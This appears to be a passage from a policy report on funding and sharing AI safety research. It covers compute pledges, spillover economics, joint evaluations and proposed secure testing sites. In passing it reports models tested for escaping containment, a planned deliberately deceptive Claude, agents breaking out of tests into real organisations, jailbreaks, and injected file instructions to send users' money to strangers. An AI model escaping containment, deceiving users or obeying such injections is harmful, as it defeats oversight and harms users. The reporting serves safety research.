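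Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more uniform method, in which each firm would log every computing job, classify it and publish the totals. They estimate that robust auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if firms tried to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, the error would be at least as large as the whole safety share that Anthropic reported. In that case, the method would detect a sharp cut in capability research more reliably than it would measure safety research.

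### What became of OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and set up a team called Superalignment to do the work. Less than a year later, the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team.

The OpenAI team never received the 20 per cent of compute it was promised, or anything close to it, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team who spoke to Fortune (2024). They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips even though it was still far below that share. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

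The promise was also vague. According to Quartz, one person told Fortune that OpenAI had never settled whether it meant 20 per cent or 5 per cent a year for four years. OpenAI later described it as a commitment to AI safety in general, which would let it count work by other teams. On that reading, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI kept the promise, because it has not published the amounts.

A pledge based on the compute a firm already has also becomes a smaller share of the firm's total compute as the firm grows. If OpenAI's compute grew tenfold, 20 per cent of what it had in 2023 would be 2 per cent of the new total.

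An AI firm that gives more compute to safety research has less for other uses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a firm that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, taking the extra compute from capability research delays new capabilities, but taking it from customers does not. In one version, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent when capabilities advance at full speed, and moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts it to 51 per cent. These numbers follow from Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts.

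In a result more relevant to OpenAI's pledge, Gan finds that a firm usually loses little by committing to a fixed share before it knows how well safety research works, except when safety work also advances capability. A firm could therefore reasonably make such a promise, though keeping it would mean giving up revenue or research time.

### Grants from governments and charities

Most available figures for funding outside the firms are for grants. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice as much as the year before. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced plans to give $20 million to $40 million. Schmidt Sciences has started a $10 million programme for basic research on AI safety. Government grants seem to have overtaken charitable ones around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up institutes or programmes.

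Adding these figures up would give a misleading total, because some are plans, some are multi-year commitments, and money that one funder passes to another may be counted twice. A government institute's budget may also cover testing and advice to ministers.

*AI Safety Ecosystem Research* describes the fullest attempt to estimate the staff and annual spending of every organisation working on AI safety, a project done for MATS Research in spring 2026. The project relied almost entirely on public information, so its estimates are likely to be weakest for AI firms. The totals are due in a separate report.

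### Why firms keep the work inside

Much of this research needs the firm's own models and computers. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has teams of its strongest models try to escape their test environment, reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. The tests are meant to find weaknesses in OpenAI's own containment, so running them on another firm's computers would not serve that purpose.

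Anthropic made a broader version of this argument in its early years. In 2023 its researcher Evan Hubinger was planning to train a version of Claude to deceive users and then test whether standard safety training removed the deception. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes the project and the company's view that leading on safety requires building advanced models. That view also justifies the company's main business, so it deserves some caution. Researchers can now do many experiments like Hubinger's on open-weight models.

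Safety research can also improve the product. Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). A model that ignores instructions can be dangerous, and it annoys users in most settings, so a firm has a commercial reason to fix it. But Anthropic's draft prospectus for investors described the returns on its safety investments as unclear.

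The third reason is secrecy. A full account of how a fault arose has to describe the training that produced it, and a rival could learn from that. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, which shows how seriously firms take this risk. In-house research also lets a firm decide whether and when to publish an embarrassing result.

Reactor manufacturers had similar reasons for doing private research, and they still paid into joint projects. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D*, a theoretical study of two competing firms, treats a mix of private and joint research as normal. In its model, joint research makes up between 20 and 80 per cent of the total, and each kind makes the other more productive. Firms that do a lot of private research may therefore still gain from joint research.

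The fuel makers in FIDES-II had a reason to pool money because they all faced the same regulatory limit. AI firms mostly lack this reason. They largely set their own thresholds for releasing a model, and a firm can meet its thresholds without a rival's agreement or shared data.

### When cooperation raises research spending

The standard economic model of joint research comes from *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988). Two firms sell the same product. Each pays for research that lowers its production costs, and some of the saving spills over to the other. They then compete for customers.

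Let x be the amount by which a firm's own research lowers its cost per unit, and β the fraction of that saving its rival gets for free. If β is 0, nothing leaks, and if it is 1, the rival benefits as much as the firm that paid. When each firm chooses its research alone, it settles on:

x = M(2 − β) / (4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β))

When the firms choose their research together, but still compete for customers, each settles on:

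x = M(1 + β) / (4.5bγ − (1 + β)²)

M is the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the starting cost per unit, b is how quickly the price falls as the firms sell more, and γ is how quickly research becomes more expensive. Research that saves x costs γx²/2. The table uses invented values of $100 for M, 1 for b and 2 for γ.

| Leakage, β | Cost saving, firms acting alone | Cost saving, firms cooperating | Research spending per firm, alone | Research spending per firm, cooperating |
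|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $26.3 | $15.9 | $693 | $252 |
| 0.5 | $22.2 | $22.2 | $494 | $494 |
| 0.8 | $17.5 | $31.3 | $308 | $977 |

As leakage rises from 0.2 to 0.8, firms acting alone cut their spending by more than half, because more of the benefit goes to a competitor. Cooperating firms spend almost four times as much.

The two columns cross where β is one half because the two effects of a firm's research on its rival cancel there. The research lowers the firm's own costs, which takes sales from the rival, but it also leaks and lowers the rival's costs. With these values, each $1 that one firm saves changes the other's output by (2β − 1)/3 units. The rival sells 0.2 units more when β is 0.8 and 0.2 units fewer when it is 0.2. Firms that choose their research together take this effect into account, so they do more research than they would separately when it helps the other firm and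 less when it hurts.

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's 1990 erratum restates that when little research leaks between firms, those that do not cooperate spend more on research and produce more than those that do. A misprinted inequality had obscured this half of the result in the original article.

### Which safety results leak

For AI firms, a cheaper way to make a model that customers will trust is roughly equivalent to a lower production cost. How much of the saving also reaches competitors depends on the kind of research result.

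Rival firms can easily use general methods once someone publishes them. If retraining on a certain kind of example reduces deception in several models, a rival can try it the same week. A firm can also run a good test of biological knowledge on its own model, whoever wrote the test. Information about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, can also be useful to rivals when the same jailbreak works on more than one model.

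Measurements of one model's faults are much less useful to other firms, because they rarely apply to another developer's model. Monitoring software is of intermediate use to them, because a firm can keep the code secret but its employees take their experience with them when they change jobs.

The model therefore supports joint work on tests, attacks and general methods. It does not support a joint programme on faults specific to one firm's training. It suggests that cooperation there could reduce spending, because two firms competing to sell the more reliable AI system might both prefer to agree to do less.

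Two features of AI safety fit the model badly. First, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin treat leakage as fixed, whereas an AI firm can often choose between publishing a method and hiding it. Hiding a method leaves little leakage, but rivals must then discover it again. Second, the firms in the model consider only their own profits, while much of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to people who buy nothing from either firm.

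Suppose a study of how to prevent a rare but very harmful failure costs $10 million, and is worth $1 million to each of four firms and $50 million to everyone else. The study is worth only $4 million to the firms together, so they will not pay for it even if they cooperate perfectly.

### What rival firms have done together

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Later that year they and several charitable funders set up the AI Safety Fund, which makes grants to independent researchers. The charitable funders include Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

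The AI Safety Fund has a little over $10 million, some of it from charities, and has made two rounds of grants. Its entire budget is about 0.1 per cent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in six months. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the fund chose the second group of grants from more than 100 proposals. At the costs of published safety studies, $10 million could pay the compute bills of hundreds of small experiments, but not of a frontier training run.

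The fund's results include tests that every developer can use. It supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which examines whether an AI model could help someone do dangerous work with viruses, and a similar set of questions about bacteria, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. Results like these are the most likely to benefit firms that did not pay for them, so under the spillover model, firms should gain from funding them jointly.

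The Meridian Institute originally ran the fund independently. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over, so the firms' own association now manages a fund meant to support independent research.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum also exchange information about threats and weaknesses in their models. The Forum's current work includes a framework for assessing jailbreaks, which is open for public comment until 21 December 2026. This work is more like the shared databases of reactor faults than like LOFT.

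OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. With some of the safeguards around the models disabled, Anthropic's researchers looked for flattery, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and the ability to undermine safety tests. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's models. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) reports that, across the two sets of tests, reasoning models from both firms resisted jailbreaks, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was more vulnerable.

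The exercise showed that competitors could test each other's models and publish unflattering results without a joint budget or a shared laboratory. However, it covered only models that were already publicly available. By the time the findings appeared in August, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which it said improved on some of the behaviour tested (OpenAI, 2025). Regular tests of unreleased models would be more useful, but each firm would have to give a competitor early access to its products.

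The firms have since begun working together on rules. In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that OpenAI had been developing a safety framework with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). He gave no details. Lawyers have warned that American competition law might treat coordination among the large developers as an agreement to restrict output. Amodei suggested that the government consider an exemption for safety work, but Lehane thought this was unnecessary. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller AI company, argued that the leading firms could use stricter safety rules to protect their lead.

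### Is private funding enough?

There is a good case for leaving most of the research to the firms, which have the models, the chips and many of the specialists, and can apply a result immediately. Under the hypothetical split used earlier, six months of one firm's safety compute would cost more than four times what Longview directed in a year. Firms have also accepted some commercial losses for safety. OpenAI paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns.

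But those decisions do not show that the firms fund enough research. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after its agents attacked Hugging Face. David Robinson, a former safety transparency lead at OpenAI, called the company's approach reactive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. He thought AI firms should learn from safety experts in fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation. Reactor engineers, for instance, studied severed pipes and melting fuel without waiting for accidents.

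Safety research also has to compete with model development inside the firm. Anthropic told investors that the two compete for finite compute, money and skilled researchers, and that the company needs a steady stream of new models to stay competitive. The Superalignment team lost that kind of competition despite a public promise of resources.

Commercial pressure affects some kinds of safety research more than others. A firm has good commercial reasons to pay for work that makes its next model more obedient or keeps its agents from breaking into other companies' computers. It has much less reason to pay for a study that would take longer than its release schedule allows, repeat a rival's experiment, or show that its own product should stay off the market. Nobody has established how much safety research is needed, so it is unclear whether the total is too small, but there is better evidence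 that private funding neglects studies of these last three kinds.

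## Shared facilities for AI safety research

Someone else has to pay for the safety studies that AI firms neglect. Governments, charities and some AI firms already pool money, computers and staff for safety research. Most of what they share is either cheap or useful for many other purposes, so it has little in common with a test reactor. Facilities that would resemble one have been proposed but not built.

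### Public compute

Britain's AI Research Resource gives researchers, companies and public bodies time on supercomputers. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) puts the cost of its first stage at £250 million, centred on two machines, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. The government has since pledged more than £1 billion to make the programme twenty times larger by 2030. According to *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026), Isambard-AI cost £225 million, fills a room about half the size of a tennis court and ranks 15th in the world.

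Isambard-AI, Britain's best public computer, has about 5,400 chips and could train one of the *Deep Ignorance* models in roughly three hours. The hypothetical frontier training run of 160 million chip-hours would occupy the whole machine for more than three years. Isambard-AI is therefore much larger than most published safety studies require, but much too small for the few that need their own frontier model.

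The programme is also national. Cambridge's chips are free to British researchers and start-ups, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, which gives cancer vaccines and environmental modelling as example uses. Safety researchers have to compete for computing time with projects like these.

The American equivalent, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), began as a pilot in January 2024. It has supported more than 800 research projects with help from over 25 private partners, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*, but Congress has not made it permanent. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run it (Bruch, 2026).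 The award covers operations, management and coordination, but no research or new machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Running the NAIRR therefore costs about $7 million a year, not counting the computers, which others have bought.

NSF is also starting a $100 million programme of regional hubs, where states, universities, companies and charities pool their resources to build and run computers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the partners would obtain compute "at a scale that no individual stakeholder, and no federal program, could achieve alone", according to NSF. This is the usual explanation for shared test reactors, applied to American states. However, in FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*, Ellen Zegura, who then led NSF's computer science directorate, said the agency would be "priced out"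 of the very highest end of computing and should aim for the level below.

European countries buy computers together. The LUMI supercomputer in Finland cost more than €200 million. The European Union paid half, Finland paid about a quarter, and a group of other countries paid the rest in return for machine time in proportion to their shares. The Jules Horowitz Reactor has similar terms, but LUMI's partners didn't have to wait decades to use what they had paid for. They also risked little if one scientific question lost its importance, because a supercomputer has many other uses.

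LUMI shows that countries will share construction costs when a facility is quick to build and has many uses. It is weaker evidence about safety research, because the partners mainly bought machine time for their own researchers and, unlike LOFT's members, did not need to agree on a common set of experiments.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in 2025, is the largest pooled fund for AI safety research described here. Alignment means getting AI systems to act as people intend. AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The average grant was about £450,000. Some recipients also get cloud computing and credits for using commercial models, or help from AISI's researchers.

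OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the money, and the projects are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The other partners are:

- public bodies: the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), UK Research and Innovation, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency
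- companies: Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services
- charities and private investors: Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy

At least some of the money stayed in the country that provided it. The Canadian AI institute Amii (2026) reports that two of its projects received Alignment Project funding through CIFAR's programme. Four Canadian researchers were chosen in all. A national funder can join such a scheme without having to justify to its government paying for a laboratory abroad.

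The Alignment Project's fund is slightly larger than the €27.1 million that FIDES-II members pledged over six years for reactor experiments, but it is divided among more than 60 projects, compared with nine programmes in FIDES-II. Much of the difference comes from the cost of test reactors, since an alignment researcher usually needs a salary and some rented chips. A grant of £450,000 can pay for a whole study. If one partner leaves, the others can continue with fewer grants, whereas LOFT's members could not have kept only part of their reactor running.

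Small grants are also easy to stop. In February 2026 the British government promised a second round for that summer. AISI now says on the project's page that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

AISI also receives in-kind contributions. In October 2026 Nvidia agreed to give it computing capacity for testing AI agents and developing ways to make them safer, according to trend's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK*. Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies whose models AISI tests, so it has a commercial interest in the results, though a less direct one than the developers have.

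### A shared copy of a large open model

The National Deep Inference Fabric, an NSF project led by Northeastern University, comes closest to a test reactor in how researchers use it. The project keeps large open-weight models running on shared chips. Researchers send it short programs that read or change a model's activations while the model produces an answer, and it returns the results. Several people can experiment on the same running copy of a model, much as several countries could put fuel rods in one reactor.

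Large models are awkward to run because all the weights have to fit in the chips' memory. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 11 chips, and in practice it usually runs on two servers with eight each. At $2.50 an hour per chip, the 16 chips cost $40 an hour, or about $350,000 a year if the model runs continuously.

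A university group could afford $320 for an eight-hour day. But researchers doing this kind of work spend much of the day reading results, and the rented chips would sit idle. On a shared copy of the model, someone else's experiment can run in the meantime. Sharing also spares each group the engineering of setting up such a large model. These savings are useful, but a determined group could manage without them. The project cannot offer the same access to a closed model unless its developer hands over the weights.

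### The institutes' joint tests

Government institutes have tested models together since 2024 through a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when the United Kingdom also became its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The American institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* covers some of its recent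 work).

The network began with a pilot in October and November 2024. American, British and Singaporean teams tested the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, on school mathematics, reading and general knowledge in 14 languages. They knew models already did very well on some of these tests. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* says the aim was to learn how to test jointly, and the teams recorded the choices each made.

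For the second exercise, in February 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes translated questions about privacy, crime and other risks into ten languages and put them to two open-weight models. Another model graded the answers. Its grades looked fairly consistent across languages, but native speakers found errors in them, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi, for which less training text exists. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) also describes a cybersecurity test with 13,000 prompts, each run ten times. The members used the same software for this test, so they spent less time reconciling their results than they had in the pilot.

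The third exercise tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants, all the members except the United States. They assembled 158 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information and translated them from English into eight other languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The agents used imitation tools, so a mistake could not hurt anyone.

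The agents behaved safely in about 40 per cent of the English tasks, according to AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The two models' best results in any language were about 57 and 35 per cent. In an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, the highest rates were around 99 per cent. The two exercises used different models and questions, so the gap is only rough evidence that agents are harder to make safe. The models used as judges disagreed with human reviewers in 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and were too lenient in most languages.

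In a separate set of cybersecurity tests, faults in the simulated computers affected between 13 and 40 per cent of the tasks that the agents failed. The testers may therefore have underestimated the two agents, although a more capable agent would probably have found a way round the faults. Doubling the number of tokens an agent could use made almost no difference, but AISI warns that this may not hold for stronger models.

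The published accounts do not include a budget, but the compute was probably cheap. Cybench, one of the cybersecurity benchmarks, has 40 tasks. With ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a model could use at most a billion tokens. At input prices, that would cost about $100 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $15,000 with Claude Opus 4.1. Staff almost certainly cost more. The report names 70 contributors, and if each worked on it for two weeks at $150 an hour, their time was worth $840,000.

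The exercises required people who could tell whether an agent's answer in Kiswahili or Korean was safe, and some assurance that the other members would accept the results, but no member needed the others' money. The exercises are closer to the NEA's databases of equipment failures than to its reactor projects, because each new member brings something that the others lack.

The network has started to turn these lessons into common practice. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, which covers how outside evaluators should choose tests, get the best performance out of a model and keep records. In October Britain and Canada agreed to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

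The most ambitious promise came on 9 November, in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Nine countries and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for them. The repository could contain test results, benchmarking tools and methods for attacking a model's safeguards. If the signatories do this, fewer groups will have to pay for the same test. But the declaration has no budget or deadline, and neither the United States nor Google signed it.

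### Secure sites and cyber ranges

None of the joint exercises covered unreleased closed models, which each institute gets through its own arrangements. Those arrangements can fail for reasons outside the institute's control. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them. The US government lifted the block on 11 October, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. He acknowledged that a country relying on another's technology could not count on permanent access.

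One alternative is a secure site where several developers would place copies of their closed models for approved outsiders to study. A developer might trust a well-guarded public site with its model more than dozens of separate laboratories. Researchers could compare rival models on the same equipment, and a small country could send two specialists without negotiating with every company.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run a similar programme since July 2026. Outside organisations can submit test questions to a closed environment, and developers can submit models to answer them. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, the purpose is to keep the questions secret so that nobody can train a model on the answers. The first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme shows that two parties who don't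 trust each other with their data may both trust a public laboratory. However, developers would want much stronger protection for the weights of a frontier model, because these are a far more valuable secret than a set of test questions.

A cyber range is an isolated network of imitation companies and servers that an AI agent can attack without harming anyone. The need for secure ranges became obvious after agents broke out of badly secured tests and into real organisations. On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. They wanted advanced models to be isolated from outside networks at first. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the request and has argued that the recent incidents are mainly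 engineering failures.

The expensive part of a range is the unpublished software flaws it contains. Chris Canal quoted $50,000 to $100,000 for each flaw, so a range with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million to stock, and ten institutes that each bought their own set would spend $10 million to $20 million. They could buy one set and copy it, since a range is mostly software, but every extra user makes a leak more likely. If the flaws leaked, the software makers would fix them, which would make the test less realistic, or criminals would use them before then. The institutes might sensibly share the design of a range and buy some of the flaws separately.

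### A jointly trained frontier model

The boldest proposals would give a group of countries its own frontier model. Their usual example is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954 because none wanted to build large accelerators alone.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described an early, more modest version, an "AI Safety Project" that would bring together leading researchers to work only on safety, with plenty of compute and access to advanced models. The two main difficulties it identified were that the project might draw safety researchers away from the firms whose models most needed their work, and that the firms might not share those models. Both difficulties have since become more serious, because the firms now employ many more of these specialists and guard their methods more closely.

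Others proposed training the models jointly as well. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis suggested that only a single multinational organisation should be allowed to develop the most advanced AI. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a plan for a European "CERN for AI" that would cost roughly €30–35 billion in its first three years. The European Commission has also compared its AI gigafactories to CERN. These are large data centres for which it announced a €20 billion fund in February 2025. They would provide compute to companies and researchers, who would not have to train anything together.

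The research argument for a joint model is strong. The members would own the weights, the training data and every checkpoint, so nobody could limit their access. They could also train two frontier models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and compare them, which no firm has much reason to pay for.

The most obvious objection to the Brussels plan is its cost, which works out at €10 billion to €12 billion a year. Anthropic alone spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in half a year. A public laboratory with a smaller budget and, unlike Anthropic, no revenue from customers would struggle to keep up with several such firms.

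A shared AI facility could also take too long to set up. Governments would have to agree on a site, shares of the cost and hiring rules before ordering any chips. Researchers can still use a reactor to study fuel if it opens ten years late, but studying a model that is a year behind the frontier may add little to what they could learn from an open-weight model.

The members would also have to protect the weights while giving access to staff from many countries, and one careless or disloyal employee could expose them. Even without a theft, staff would take home knowledge of how to build powerful models, so a project meant to make AI safer could spread dangerous capabilities. The project would also add a competitor to the race unless governments restricted existing firms at the same time. Hausenloy and his co-authors accepted this and proposed banning advanced development elsewhere, which would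 be far harder to negotiate than a research budget. China wants to build separate institutions for governing AI, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

A cheaper option is to pay a firm to train a second model for comparison. If a developer is about to train a model on filtered data, ten countries could pay it to train another without the filter. At a hypothetical price of $400 million, each country would pay $40 million. The firm would keep the weights on its own computers. It is unclear whether any firm would agree to this or let the countries publish their findings.

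### Applying the conditions for cost-driven sharing

The table applies the conditions under which cost gives countries a reason to share a facility.

| What is shared | Large cost, hard to divide | Useful to many at once | Can exclude non-payers | Little commercial harm | Willing host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public compute | For the machine, but not for each user | Time is limited; published results are useful to all | Yes | Yes | Yes |
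| Alignment Project | No | Yes | Not once researchers publish | Mostly | Yes, Britain |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | Partly | Yes | From the service, but not from published results | Yes, the models are open | Yes |
| Institutes' joint tests | No | Yes | The members publish their main findings | Yes, so far | Yes, in turn |
| Secure site for closed models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Uncertain; developers must agree too |
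| Cyber range | Partly, because software is easy to copy | Yes | Yes, and secrecy is necessary | Mostly | Likely |
| Joint frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the weights stay secret | No, it could compete with firms | Uncertain |

Most existing programmes do not meet the cost condition, so their members must have other reasons to take part, such as language skills, common standards or a wider choice of research projects. The secure site and the joint model do meet it, but they would affect the business of the firms whose cooperation or staff they need.

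### Ten countries and a secure testing site

The secure site is the more affordable of the two, so the estimate below covers its cost. Its figures are invented, though the staff and security costs are meant to be realistic for a site that guards something very valuable. For comparison, the NAIRR operations centre, which has no closed models to protect, costs $7 million a year.

| Item | Assumption | $ million a year |
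|---|---|---|
| Secure building | $60 million, repaid over 20 years at 4 per cent | 4.4 |
| Chips and network | 1,000 chips at $40,000 each, repaid over 4 years at 4 per cent | 11.0 |
| Power and maintenance | Flat sum | 3.0 |
| Staff | 60 people at $250,000 each | 15.0 |
| Guards, inspections and trial break-ins | Flat sum | 5.0 |
| **Fixed cost, F** | | **38.4** |
| Evaluations | 12 a year at an extra $0.3 million each | 3.6 |
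| Coordination, K | Flat sum | 3.0 |
| **Total** | | **45.0** |

If ten countries split the bill equally, each would pay $4.5 million a year. Under the usual arrangement for reactor projects, the host would pay $22.5 million and the other nine $2.5 million each. A large country could afford the whole site, which costs far less than Isambard-AI did, but it would probably not think the results worth $45 million a year to itself.

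Suppose there are five frontier developers. Each country values a year of results on open-weight models at $2 million, and results on closed models at another $1 million per developer. If all five developers take part, the results are worth $7 million to each country and $70 million to the group of ten.

The countries don't need a secure site to study open-weight models. They could employ 20 people for $5 million, spend the same $3.6 million on 12 evaluations, rent 240,000 chip-hours for $0.6 million and allow $1 million for coordination. This programme would cost $10.2 million a year, or about $1 million per country, and produce results worth $20 million, for a net gain of $9.8 million. A secure site is worth building only if its net gain would be larger.

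| Developers that grant access | Value of results ($ million) | Gain from the secure site ($ million) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 | 25 | Secure site |
| 4 | 60 | 15 | Secure site |
| 3 | 50 | 5 | Rented chips |
| 2 | 40 | −5 | Rented chips |
| 0 | 20 | −25 | Rented chips |

At least four of the five developers have to take part. With three, the site would still be worth more than it costs, but the countries would gain more by renting chips and studying open models. Any two developers could therefore undermine the project by staying out, which gives them considerable influence over what the site may test and publish. Governments could reduce that influence by legally requiring developers to provide access.

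If every developer withdrew after the site opened, the members should close it, since running it would cost $29.6 million a year for results worth $20 million. They would still owe $15.4 million a year for the building and the chips. They could rent out or sell the chips, so most of the lasting loss would be the $4.4 million a year for the building.

When the developers cooperate, placing outside evaluators inside their firms is also cheaper than the site. Anthropic gave access to a team of six from METR. At the same salary of $250,000, a team of that size at each of the five firms would cost $7.5 million a year, a sixth of the cost of the site, because the firms already have the chips, guards and buildings. The open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026) calls for several independent organisations at each firm, with full control over what they write.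 Three such teams at every firm would cost half as much as the site.

The extra money would buy the countries equipment that no developer controls and a place to compare competing developers' models directly. They could also finish a study after a developer no longer wanted it to continue, as long as the agreement did not let the developer withdraw its model.
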